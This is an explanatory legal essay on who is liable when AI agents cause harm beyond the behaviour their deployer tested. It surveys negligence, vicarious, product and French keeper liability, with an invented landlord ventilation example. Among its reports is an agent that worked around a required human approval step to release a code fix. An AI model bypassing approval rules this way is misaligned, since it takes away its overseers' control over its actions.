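# Liability for harm caused by AI agents outside the behaviour their deployer assessed

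## AI agents, assessed behaviour and claims for harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools or devices, with little human direction at each step. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and schedule appointments. When an agent injures someone or costs them money, the victim cannot sue the agent. AI agents have no legal personality, so they cannot own property, make contracts in their own right or bear liability, according to a 2026 overview in Solicitors Journal. The victim must instead claim against a person or a company, and private law (the law of claims between people and companies, as opposed to criminal or regulatory law) provides several ways to determine which one.

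In the hard cases, a business has usually tested an agent, recorded what it tested and deployed it, and the agent has then harmed someone by doing something nobody tested. The record may seem to prove that the business took care, but it may also seem to show what the business forgot to check.

### Agents, workflows and the firms behind them

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots. The model breaks a goal into steps and picks a tool for each one. The tools are mostly ordinary code for tasks such as querying a database or sending a payment. An agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until a human acts on it. That difference is central to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA, a government body, gathered more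 than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives to work through the problem.

The law professor Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), compares ordinary software to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses the button. Neither the developer nor the deployer of an AI system fully determines its behaviour in advance. How much that matters in practice depends on two things that IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes. These are the range of actions open to the agent, which its tools and permissions determine, and its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose its own steps without a human approving them. An agent that can browse the web and change files, but needs approval at every step, has a wide range of actions and little autonomy.

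An agent workflow consists of several agents and tools connected so that the output of one triggers the actions of another. The agents may work in sequence, under the supervision of one agent, or all at once, passing tasks to one another. Errors spread through these connections. In IMDA's supply-chain example, one agent invents an inventory figure and the agents after it order far too much stock. Agents can also conflict when none of them is malfunctioning. For example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue agent blocks refunds above a set amount.

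Many firms may be involved in an AI agent. IMDA distinguishes between model developers, tool providers, platform providers, firms that assemble agents, the businesses and individuals who use them, and affected third parties. The developer and the deployer matter most for liability. The developer is the firm that builds the AI model or agent. The deployer is the business that uses an agent in its own operations or offers it to customers. One company can be both. A model's developer chooses the training data and runs safety tests on the model, but sees little of the setting in which it will work. The deployer knows the setting and decides what the agent may read, write or delete, but usually cannot repair the model.

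### What an assessment covers

IMDA's framework, which is guidance and not law, gives a fair picture of how a careful business tests an agent before deployment. The business checks whether the agent completes the task accurately, follows company procedures, asks for human approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs. It also checks how the agent handles errors and unusual situations. The framework advises testing the whole chain of steps as well as the final answer, and running agents both individually and together in conditions close to real ones. It also advises repeating the tests, because the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs.

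The assessed envelope is the set of tasks, tools, conditions and behaviours that the business tested and recorded. It can include unwanted behaviour. When Google and Singaporean government agencies tested an agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance, the agent often included personal details that the application did not need. A deployer that has recorded such behaviour can hardly claim later that it was a surprise.

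An envelope also reflects what the testers were worried about. City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, was chiefly worried that its internal agent system would leak data to employees without access rights, so its testers used seven user accounts across four business domains and tried to coax restricted information out of the system. This was a sensible way to look for leaks, but it provided very little evidence of whether the system would, for example, summarise a hotel's revenue correctly.

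Workflows with several agents make the gaps much larger. If each of three agents can respond in ten ways, one round of exchanges has 1,000 possible outcomes and two rounds have a million. IMDA warns that the number of outcomes grows exponentially when such agents work together, and that testing each agent alone cannot predict their combined behaviour. Some failures appear only after the agents have run together for a while under realistic conditions. When an agent deals with another company's systems, the deployer may have no way to inspect them.

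### Three ways to leave the assessed envelope

The simplest case to describe is a new use, as when a clinic tests an agent for booking appointments and then lets it decide which patients can safely wait. A person has moved the unchanged agent to a job that the assessment did not cover, and a court can ask whether that decision was sensible.

A system can change while its job stays the same, as when the developer releases a new version of the model or the deployer replaces one tool with another. The old test results then no longer describe the system in use. Small changes can have large effects in a complicated workflow, which is why IMDA suggests a light review for a reworded instruction and a full one for a model update. Here too there is a human decision to examine, although the developer may have made it without the deployer noticing.

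New behaviour in the intended use is a harder case. The agent is doing the job that the deployer tested, with the same parts, but does something that never came up in the tests. One member of IMDA's group described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve any change before it went live, but was off work in another time zone. The agent, whose job and parts had not changed, recognised the approval rule, worked around it and released the fix. Lawyers and engineers often call this emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from an agent's learning or from interaction between agents.

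IMDA thinks much the same events should trigger a fresh review: a shift of domain, a model update or tool modification, and anomalous behaviour. Its list also includes changes in regulation. Real incidents will not always fit only one of these categories. A model update might cause strange behaviour that appears only months later, and the developer and the deployer would then have opposing interests in whether the incident is attributed to the update or described as anomalous behaviour.

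### An invented example: the landlord's ventilation

In this invented example, a landlord buys three AI agents for a building with flats and a shop. One agent reads tenants' messages, one schedules repairs and one controls the ventilation. The landlord connects them into a workflow, tests 500 scenarios and records them all. The agents do not instruct one another in any of these scenarios.

Tenants later complain about noise, and the agents switch the ventilation off overnight. Carbon monoxide from a boiler injures a tenant, and the shop loses €40,000 of trade during the evacuation.

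The landlord is the deployer here, and whoever built the agents is a developer. The agents were handling messages and ventilation, as the landlord intended, and nobody had changed a component, so this is new behaviour in the intended use. The tenant suffered bodily injury, while the shop suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Ventilation does not produce carbon monoxide, so a fault in the boiler or its upkeep might also be partly to blame.

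### Four routes to compensation

IMDA's group surveyed the routes to compensation, focusing mainly on Singapore law. In July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues did the same for English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology. Neither document binds a court.

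**Contract.** A claimant must prove an agreement with the defendant, a promise in it that the defendant broke, and a loss that the breach caused and that the parties could reasonably have contemplated. The tenant would start with the lease. Ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a developer's promise to the landlord would normally not directly help the tenant or the shop. Contract matters more between the businesses. Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on the English statement's expert group, writes in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement treats contract as the main way of sharing out liability along the supply chain. The parties can also plan for behaviour that nobody has tested. IMDA gives the hypothetical example of a company that lets its purchasing agent act alone all week and has a contractual right to reverse the purchases once a human has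 reviewed them. A party with more bargaining power can also use the contract to push the risk onto the others.

A claim in negligence doesn't require a contract. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The tenant might argue that the landlord should have tested the agents together. The shop faces an extra difficulty, because English law compensates pure economic loss through negligence only in limited circumstances. Proof is difficult for both, because training, system design and the user's instructions may all have contributed to what an agent did, and the firms being sued hold much of the evidence. Whittaker reports that, under the English statement's analysis, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose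 model mostly will not be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others tested too little. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the same statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own.

**Liability for another's acts.** An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself, which lawyers call vicarious liability. In English law the claimant must prove that somebody committed a wrong, that this person's relationship with the defendant was employment or something close to it, and that the wrong was closely connected with that relationship. Whittaker reports that the English statement rejects vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts, because the system is not a legal person. A landlord would therefore not be vicariously liable for an agent that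 runs the ventilation, even though its work is rather like a caretaker's, but could be liable in the usual way for a human caretaker who used the system carelessly. A defendant can also be liable under a duty that the law does not let it hand over to anyone else, such as a hospital trust's duty to its patients. A claimant who proves such a duty, and a failure to take the care it demands, can recover even if the trust blames an outside developer's defective tool. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists these duties among the points on which the final statement went further than the draft.

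In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Countries differ on whether software counts as a product. Whittaker notes that in England an AI system that is pure software probably does not, although one built into a robot would. The Law Commission intends to review the point. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Directive, expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May 2026 settled that date, but some commentaries still give 9 December. Only natural persons initially have a claim, and only for listed kinds of damage, which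 include personal injury but not lost trade on its own.

### The question in dispute

No court appears to have decided a case directly about harm caused by an AI agent of this kind, in Solicitors Journal's assessment, and there can be no judgment yet under the revised Directive. The EU's AI Act regulates AI but does not deal with private claims for compensation, and the European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported in October that recent incidents involving agents had revived calls for such a directive.

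Two questions remain open. When an agent causes harm by acting outside the behaviour its deployer assessed, who should bear the loss? And does the deployer's record of that assessment protect the deployer, expose it to liability or help shift liability to someone else? There are four competing answers.

On one view, a deployer that took reasonable care should not be liable, because the law requires people to be careful but not to predict the future. A rule that treated a business with 500 recorded tests like one with none would also give businesses no reason to test.

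Others hold that a deployer is liable for whatever its agent does, even if it tested the agent carefully. They argue that the deployer chose to give the work to a system it knew was unpredictable, and benefited from doing so.

Another group focuses on the makers rather than the deployer, and argues that makers should pay for harm caused by their defective products even when they are not at fault. Makers shape how an agent behaves, and they can spread the cost of accidents through their prices. An injured tenant should not have to work out which firm made which mistake inside a system the tenant cannot inspect.

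Others argue that the law should excuse defects that nobody could have discovered. EU law already does this through the development-risk defence, under which a maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Supporters say that without such a limit, firms would be insuring the public against dangers that were undiscoverable at the time, and some useful products would never reach the market.

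## The view that reasonable care should protect a deployer

Defenders of fault-based liability argue that a deployer should pay only for harm from risks it could reasonably have reduced and didn't. In their view, a business can choose, test, supervise and switch off its agents, but it can do very little about an accident that nobody in its position would have foreseen, and making it pay for that accident won't make the next one less likely. They treat a thorough assessment as evidence that the deployer took reasonable care.

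English and American courts already apply a reasonable-care rule by default when one stranger injures another. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues for keeping it for AI. Most legal scholars who have written about AI prefer a stricter rule, but Ramakrishnan points out that most of their proposals predate models that can both write code and order supplies. A general duty to take reasonable care covers both jobs without anyone having to classify the model first. Ramakrishnan is writing about developers, though, so some of the reasoning needs adapting before it applies to a deployer such as a landlord.

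### What the injured tenant would have to prove

In the ventilation example, the tenant should have little trouble showing that the landlord owed a duty of care. A landlord who controls the air supply to an occupied flat must take some care over it, whether a caretaker or an agent operates it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the same view in its statement of July 2026, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* covers in some detail. A radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether reading the scan by eye or with an AI tool.

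Duty is less certain further up the supply chain. The developer of the radiologist's tool may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that a radiologist would struggle to spot. A developer that has released safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty, because it has taken on some responsibility for the system. A&O Shearman thinks this creates a perverse incentive to withhold updates, but that the danger of withholding them outweighs it.

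The tenant must next prove breach, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Nobody wrote a rule telling the agents to turn the fans off at night, so the tenant can't point to a faulty line of code. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the taskforce expects courts to look instead at the data that went into a system, how people tested its outputs, whether the business chose its model sensibly, and whether it should have used AI at all.

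The taskforce considers a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output likely to be negligent. But HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the taskforce also conceded, in its January draft, that a court might accept a limit on the checking and monitoring it can reasonably expect, because AI is hard to predict. For the same reason, the court might instead decide that the professional should not have used AI at all.

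The tenant could find causation harder to prove than breach. The ordinary test is whether the injury would have happened but for the landlord's carelessness. The tenant would have to show that testing the agents together would have revealed the overnight shutdown, that the landlord would then have fixed it, and that working fans would have cleared enough of the gas. Experts might test these claims by rerunning the workflow with different inputs or safeguards. If the landlord failed to keep logs that a careful deployer would have kept, a court can interpret the gap in the tenant's favour.

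What if nobody can say whether the tests would have caught it? Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing a method that American courts use in medical cases. When a careless doctor costs a patient a chance of recovery, the court multiplies the total damages by the probability that the carelessness caused the harm. A tenant with a 40% case on causation would get 40% of the money. (English courts have so far refused to do this for personal injury.)

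The landlord might also argue that the agents' own decision broke the chain of causation between the landlord's conduct and the injury. The taskforce doubts this would work. It compares an autonomous system to a child, whose deliberate acts don't usually relieve a careless adult of liability.

The remaining requirement is remoteness, which means the harm must be of a foreseeable kind. Carbon monoxide poisoning in a badly ventilated flat is a familiar kind of harm, but two agents causing it by reacting to a noise complaint is new. Lawyers can dispute which description should decide whether the harm was foreseeable.

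### How much testing is enough

A business can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about a danger that a reasonable test would have revealed. The leading American authority is *Borel v Fibreboard*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1973. Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation for more than thirty years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with the research and test their own products, with effort proportionate to the danger. There was evidence that none of them had ever tested how their insulation affected the workers who installed it.

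Those defendants were manufacturers, and no court would expect a landlord to know what a developer knows about training models. But the reasoning also applies to what only the deployer can test, which in this case is the combination of three agents in one particular building.

Testing as much as everyone else does is not enough either. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. A radio receiver would have picked up the weather warnings, but few tug owners fitted one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A landlord who fully followed IMDA's framework would have good evidence of care, but a court could still find that following it was not enough. The taskforce calls industry guidance a "useful yardstick". Custom counts for more when the defendant is a professional,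 because English courts ask whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted the same way. A hospital that tests its agents as other good hospitals do probably has a stronger defence than the landlord.

The deployer's best protection is the rule against hindsight. In 1947 two patients were paralysed after minor operations at an English hospital. The hospital had stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), Lord Justice Denning said the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody in 1947 knew that this could happen.

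Denning also made it clear that a hospital could not expect the same leniency once the danger was known. A landlord's protection is therefore much weaker after one published report of agents shutting off a building's ventilation, or one near miss in the landlord's own logs.

German courts have developed a continuing duty from this idea. A manufacturer must keep monitoring its product after release, and must warn users or do more if a danger emerges. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a man whose Honda motorcycle had a fairing made by another company. The court held that a manufacturer may have to watch for dangers that arise when people combine its product with someone else's accessories. This closely resembles the problem of agents from different developers. The duty applies to manufacturers and not to landlords as such, but German courts also expect anyone who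 creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions against it. Connecting three agents to a ventilation system would seem to create such a danger.

### Pricing the test that the landlord skipped

Hand returned to the question of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. He proposed that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). English judges weigh much the same factors, usually without using a formula.

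Suppose that testing how the landlord's agents interact would cost €30,000 a year, and that an accident would cause a loss of €2 million. If the chance of an accident in any year is 1 in 200, the expected loss is €10,000. Spending €30,000 to avoid it would be wasteful, so the landlord was not negligent in skipping the tests. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is €40,000, and the same decision was negligent. The threshold is a chance of 1.5% a year, or about 1 in 67.

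This calculation overstates the benefit of the tests, because it assumes they would remove the whole risk. If they caught half of the dangerous interactions, they would save only €20,000 a year even at 1 in 50, and the landlord could reasonably decline to run them.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of an accident. The landlord's 500 recorded scenarios don't help to estimate it, because the agents did not instruct one another in any of them. Suppose the landlord had instead simulated 500 ordinary nights with all three agents running together, and nothing had gone wrong. A statistical rule of thumb says that, with 95% confidence, the failure rate would then be below 3 divided by the number of trials. That limit is 3 in 500 nights, which still allows for about two accidents a year. To show that the yearly risk was below 1.5%, the landlord would need about 73,000 simulated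 nights without an accident, and those nights would have to resemble real ones.

With so little evidence, one expert could put the probability at 1 in 200 and another at 1 in 50, and neither would be obviously wrong. The court would also choose between them after an accident, when the higher figure is easy to believe. Herbosch finds the economic approach useful in general but accepts that the Hand formula is hard to apply to systems this complex and unpredictable.

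A good lawyer for the tenant would probably avoid the argument by looking for a cheaper precaution. Suppose that a fixed control, which the agents could not override, would have kept the fans on whenever the boiler was running, at a cost of €500 a year. Leaving it out was negligent if the risk was greater than 1 in 4,000. The court then needn't choose between the experts, because both of their figures are far above that threshold. This is a serious danger even for a deployer with an impressive assessment, because it can't explain why it left out a simple safeguard by pointing to hundreds of recorded scenarios.

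### When nobody could have predicted the agent

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favours stricter liability, thinks that negligence claims fail when emergent behaviour causes the harm. If no one can yet predict or prevent what a system does, a court cannot name a precaution that the business should have taken.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a system despite a serious remaining risk can be careless in itself, however well the business managed the details. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid made a similar point in the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), saying that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. The woman injured by a cricket ball in that case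 lost because balls left the ground so rarely. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had answered a lawsuit by saying that their model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Those who had been sued all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument here, but the reply supports negligence law more than it helps deployers. A landlord who knew that the agents might do something strange can't use the strangeness alone as a defence. The decision to give them control of the ventilation, with no fixed limits, has to be reasonable too.

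The taskforce reaches a similar conclusion. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on the system's abilities and limits, its degree of autonomy, and the supervision that somebody exercised or should have exercised. But Mandagere reports that the taskforce also accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of the failure genuinely hard to predict. The landlord's lawyer would quote this passage about the manner of failure if the tenant's lawyer relied on the one about the kind of act.

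The taskforce is least sure about workflows like the landlord's. It acknowledges that systems with several agents can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways, and that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous systems unless the law develops.

The Law Gazette reports that Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, said at the launch that the drafters had deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be. The taskforce's statement isn't binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. A deployer would therefore be unwise to ignore this one.

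### Laws that reward a documented assessment

Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by protecting firms that document their work. In June 2025 US senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to do this, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It covers cases where a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI product to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil claims over the product's errors if it had published technical documentation, told professionals about the product's known limits and failures, and kept that information up to date. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the immunity.

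The bill would directly affect victims' claims, but it would do nothing for most deployers, because it gives immunity to the developer and leaves the doctor or lawyer who relied on the product exposed. It would also reward the developer for disclosure without rewarding the business that uses the product for testing it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

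Texas has gone further and passed a law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain harmful uses of AI. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation by testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the defence applies only to that enforcement, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. In such a suit the firm could offer its compliance as evidence of care, but the court could decide that compliance wasn't enough, as Hand did with the usual practice of tug owners.

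California has moved in the other direction. Under a 2025 law that Ramakrishnan cites, a defendant cannot escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, so a careful deployer keeps its main defences.

### The victims of careful firms

If the landlord took all the care a court could require, negligence law gives the tenant no compensation for carbon monoxide poisoning. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's statement that, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Lavy acknowledged at the launch that respondents to the consultation had raised this gap.

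Defenders of fault-based liability reply that a business has more reason to be careful if care protects it from liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. A safety programme costing $10 million would leave a 1% risk of disaster, and one costing $50 million would leave a 0.5% risk. Because the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, under no-fault liability the better programme would cut its expected loss by only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion) but cost an extra $40 million. A developer that cared only about money would refuse to upgrade, even though doing so would reduce the expected harm to others by $1 billion.

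Under a negligence rule, if the $50 million programme counts as reasonable care, the upgrade removes the developer's liability completely. That saves 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, so the upgrade is worth buying. The advantage has limits even on Ramakrishnan's figures, because under either rule this developer would not pay for a $200 million programme that would cut the risk to 0.1%. But the argument does apply to deployers, perhaps especially small ones, since a company that owns one mortgaged building could easily cause more harm than it can pay for.

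The other main reply is that liability despite reasonable care would discourage innovation. Many useful activities benefit people who never pay for them, and a business that must pay for all the harm it causes but can't charge for all the good will do too little of them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay every time someone misused an answer, it would make the model refuse far too often. Government subsidies could correct this in theory, but they would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to design such a scheme. Herbosch adds that some of AI's benefits lie in the future, so imposing liability too readily on developers and users today could delay them.

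This reply is much stronger for the developer of a general-purpose model than for a landlord. The landlord keeps most of what the ventilation agent saves, so if the agent isn't worth having once the landlord has paid for the injuries it causes, society seems to lose little by doing without it. Herbosch only partly supports the view that reasonable care should protect a deployer. He would apply negligence mainly to users who know a system's risks and use it recklessly, and would hold developers liable without fault when poor training data leads to harm.

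Under a fault rule, victims of careless firms can also go uncompensated because they can't prove the carelessness. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned. A bolder version would require the defendant to prove that it took care. If courts extended that burden to deployers, the landlord would need the record of the assessment to have a chance of winning.

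A tenant whose landlord really was careful might have to get compensation from outside the courts. Herbosch thinks there is a strong argument in some cases for society to bear part of the risk. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a public compensation scheme, but not for making victims win a lawsuit first, and doubts that the scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI.

Fault liability can also discourage testing. A business that investigates its agent's risks creates evidence that it took care, but also evidence that it knew about the dangers, and in America that knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan concedes that some firms will prefer not to investigate. No-fault liability wouldn't solve this, because a firm would still have reason to avoid producing proof that its system caused the harm. Ramakrishnan proposes adding regulation, with government bodies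 or independent experts checking before any accident that developers have properly investigated the risks.

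## The view that a deployer answers for whatever its agent does

The case for making a deployer answer for its agents starts from a comparison with a human caretaker. If a caretaker had carelessly switched off the ventilation to stop the noise complaints, the landlord would be vicariously liable to the tenant, however good the caretaker's references and training. A landlord who uses software instead gets the same work done, probably for less money, and it is hard to see why the tenant should lose a claim as a result.

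The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a campaign group, made the moral argument in a letter to state legislators: "Those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks." *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes the letter. A deployer can also buy insurance, compare suppliers and bargain for a right to recover its losses from the developer, whereas a tenant has no say in which agents the landlord uses.

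Another argument for this view is economic and concerns whether to use an agent at all. A court deciding a negligence claim can consider that question, but it usually looks at how carefully the defendant acted. Suppose the agents save the landlord €8,000 a year in wages but cause €10,000 of expected harm a year even with every reasonable precaution. The caretaker's careless mistakes would cause €1,000 of harm a year, which the landlord would have to pay for. Under a fault rule, the landlord would not be liable for the agents' harm, so switching to them would gain the landlord €9,000 a year (€8,000 in wages and €1,000 in claims). The people harmed would lose €10,000, leaving everyone together €1,000 worse off.

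If the landlord had to pay for whatever the agents did, the landlord would lose €1,000 a year by switching, and the caretaker would keep the job. The same rule wouldn't stop anyone from using safer agents. If their expected harm were €5,000 a year, the landlord would still gain €4,000 a year.

### What employers pay for

Employers are already held liable for conduct that no employer would want. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), a company ran a school boarding house for vulnerable boys, and its warden sexually abused some of them. The trial judge rejected the claim that the company had been careless in choosing or supervising the warden. The House of Lords nevertheless held the company liable because the abuse was so closely connected with the warden's job that it was fair to make the company pay. The company had undertaken to look after the boys and had given that task to the warden, who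 abused them while carrying it out.

An employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs closely connected with the work it gave the employee. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented the company for disciplining him. He sent its payroll data to the external auditors as instructed, but kept a copy and later published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity, but he was pursuing a personal vendetta and was not trying, even misguidedly, to further his employer's business. Lawyers call this a frolic, after an 1834 case in which a judge contrasted a servant on his master's business with one "on a frolic of his own".

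### Is an untested act a frolic?

A deployer might argue that an agent acting outside the behaviour the deployer assessed is in Skelton's position. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this argument in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), asking whether owners of rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties.

The comparison is poor in most cases, because a list of tested behaviours doesn't define an agent's job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer was liable even though its written instructions forbade this, because he was driving its bus to win it passengers. Since even an express ban didn't protect the employer, a deployer can hardly escape liability because it never tested for the behaviour. The landlord's agents were likewise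 doing their job when they dealt with the noise complaint, though they did it dangerously.

Treating only the behaviour the deployer assessed as part of the agent's job would also reward bad testing. A landlord who had tested only how the agents scheduled repairs could argue that anything they did to the ventilation was a frolic, meaning that it fell outside their job.

When a clinic moves a booking agent to deciding which patients can wait, the clinic has changed the agent's job, so the agent has not acted on its own account. New behaviour in the intended use is harder to classify, but even there the agent has no private motive like Skelton's. An agent that reaches its assigned goal by forbidden means looks more like the bus driver.

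Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would nevertheless allow for a frolic in American law. Yao would have courts examine the agent's log and ask whether a person set an overall objective, whether a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connects that objective to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without a human's confirmation. If no chain connects the step to the objective, the agent has substituted an aim of its own, which Yao calls a computational frolic. The user would then no longer be responsible for the agent's conduct, and the developer would be liable, even without fault, for designing a system that could drift in this way.

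If there is such a chain, Yao treats the agent as something like an independent contractor, whose customer chooses the goal but not the methods. In one example, a user wanted a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the agent agreed overnight to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Someone who hires a contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's careless methods, so Yao would not hold the user automatically responsible. Whoever gave the agent such broad powers without spending caps or approval steps would be liable instead, whether that was the developer, a tool provider or the deployer.

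The landlord would gain little from this. The log would connect the noise complaint to the fans, and the landlord joined the agents together and let them act without approval.

Yao's approach also has a wider weakness, which is that an agent has neither money nor insurance, so if the user is not liable, the victim depends entirely on recovering from someone further up the supply chain. By contrast, when an employee goes on a frolic, the victim can still sue the employee, and a contractor runs a separate business, often with its own insurance. The contractor comparison could also encourage deployers to give vague instructions and supervise less, since a user who controls the agent's methods looks like an employer. Yao partly answers this by reducing the protection of a user who knowingly grants an agent blanket authority.

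### Software commits no wrong of its own

Skelton and the warden in *Lister* had both committed wrongs, and the only question was whether their employers were also liable. A ventilation agent owes nobody a duty, so it cannot breach one. For this reason, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts.

A court could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. That would be a big change, because the court would have to decide what care to expect from software that makes different mistakes from people. An agent might read a thousand messages without getting tired, but then do something to the fans that no caretaker would consider.

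The more conventional solution is to treat the agent as a tool, so that its acts count as the deployer's. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, takes this approach and classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This establishes whose act it was, but in a negligence claim the tenant must still prove that the landlord was careless, and the landlord can again produce the 500 recorded scenarios as evidence of care. Attribution makes a deployer liable for everything its agent does only when combined with a rule that does not require fault.

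### The French rule on things in one's keeping

French law has such a rule in Article 1242 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable for damage done by things in their keeping. In the 1930 case of Lise Jand'heur, a girl knocked down by a lorry, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that keepers cannot escape liability by proving that they took care. They must show that the damage had an outside cause, such as an event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. A hidden flaw in the thing itself does not count, so a deployer probably could not escape liability by arguing that its agent's behaviour was emergent.

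Keeping a thing means having the use, direction and control of it. The court adopted this definition in 1941, when it held Franck, a doctor, not liable because a thief was driving his stolen car when it killed a postman. By analogy, a deployer might stop being the keeper of an agent that a hacker has taken over.

French lawyers disagree about whether software is a thing in this sense. The article does not distinguish between physical and intangible things, and some scholars would apply it to both. Others think it was meant for physical objects, and the justice ministry's draft reform of March 2017 would have expressly limited it to them. Whether a deployer controls an agent that chooses its own steps can also be disputed. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the Cour de cassation accepted that whoever handles a thing may not be the keeper of its internal structure. A deployer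 could use that decision to argue that the developer remains the keeper of the model.

The building's fans are physical, which might let a claimant avoid the dispute over software. But they stopped and never touched anyone, so the claimant would have to prove that the fans were in an abnormal condition and helped to cause the injury. French law also generally lets parties to a contract sue each other only under that contract. Article 1242 would therefore be more useful to a poisoned visitor than to the tenant, who has a lease. The visitor wouldn't have to show that any landlord could have predicted what the agents did.

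### A chatbot and a trading program

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is now the standard example of a business trying and failing to blame its AI. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed a flight after the death of a grandmother. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which was not the airline's policy. Moffatt relied on this and claimed the difference in fare. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

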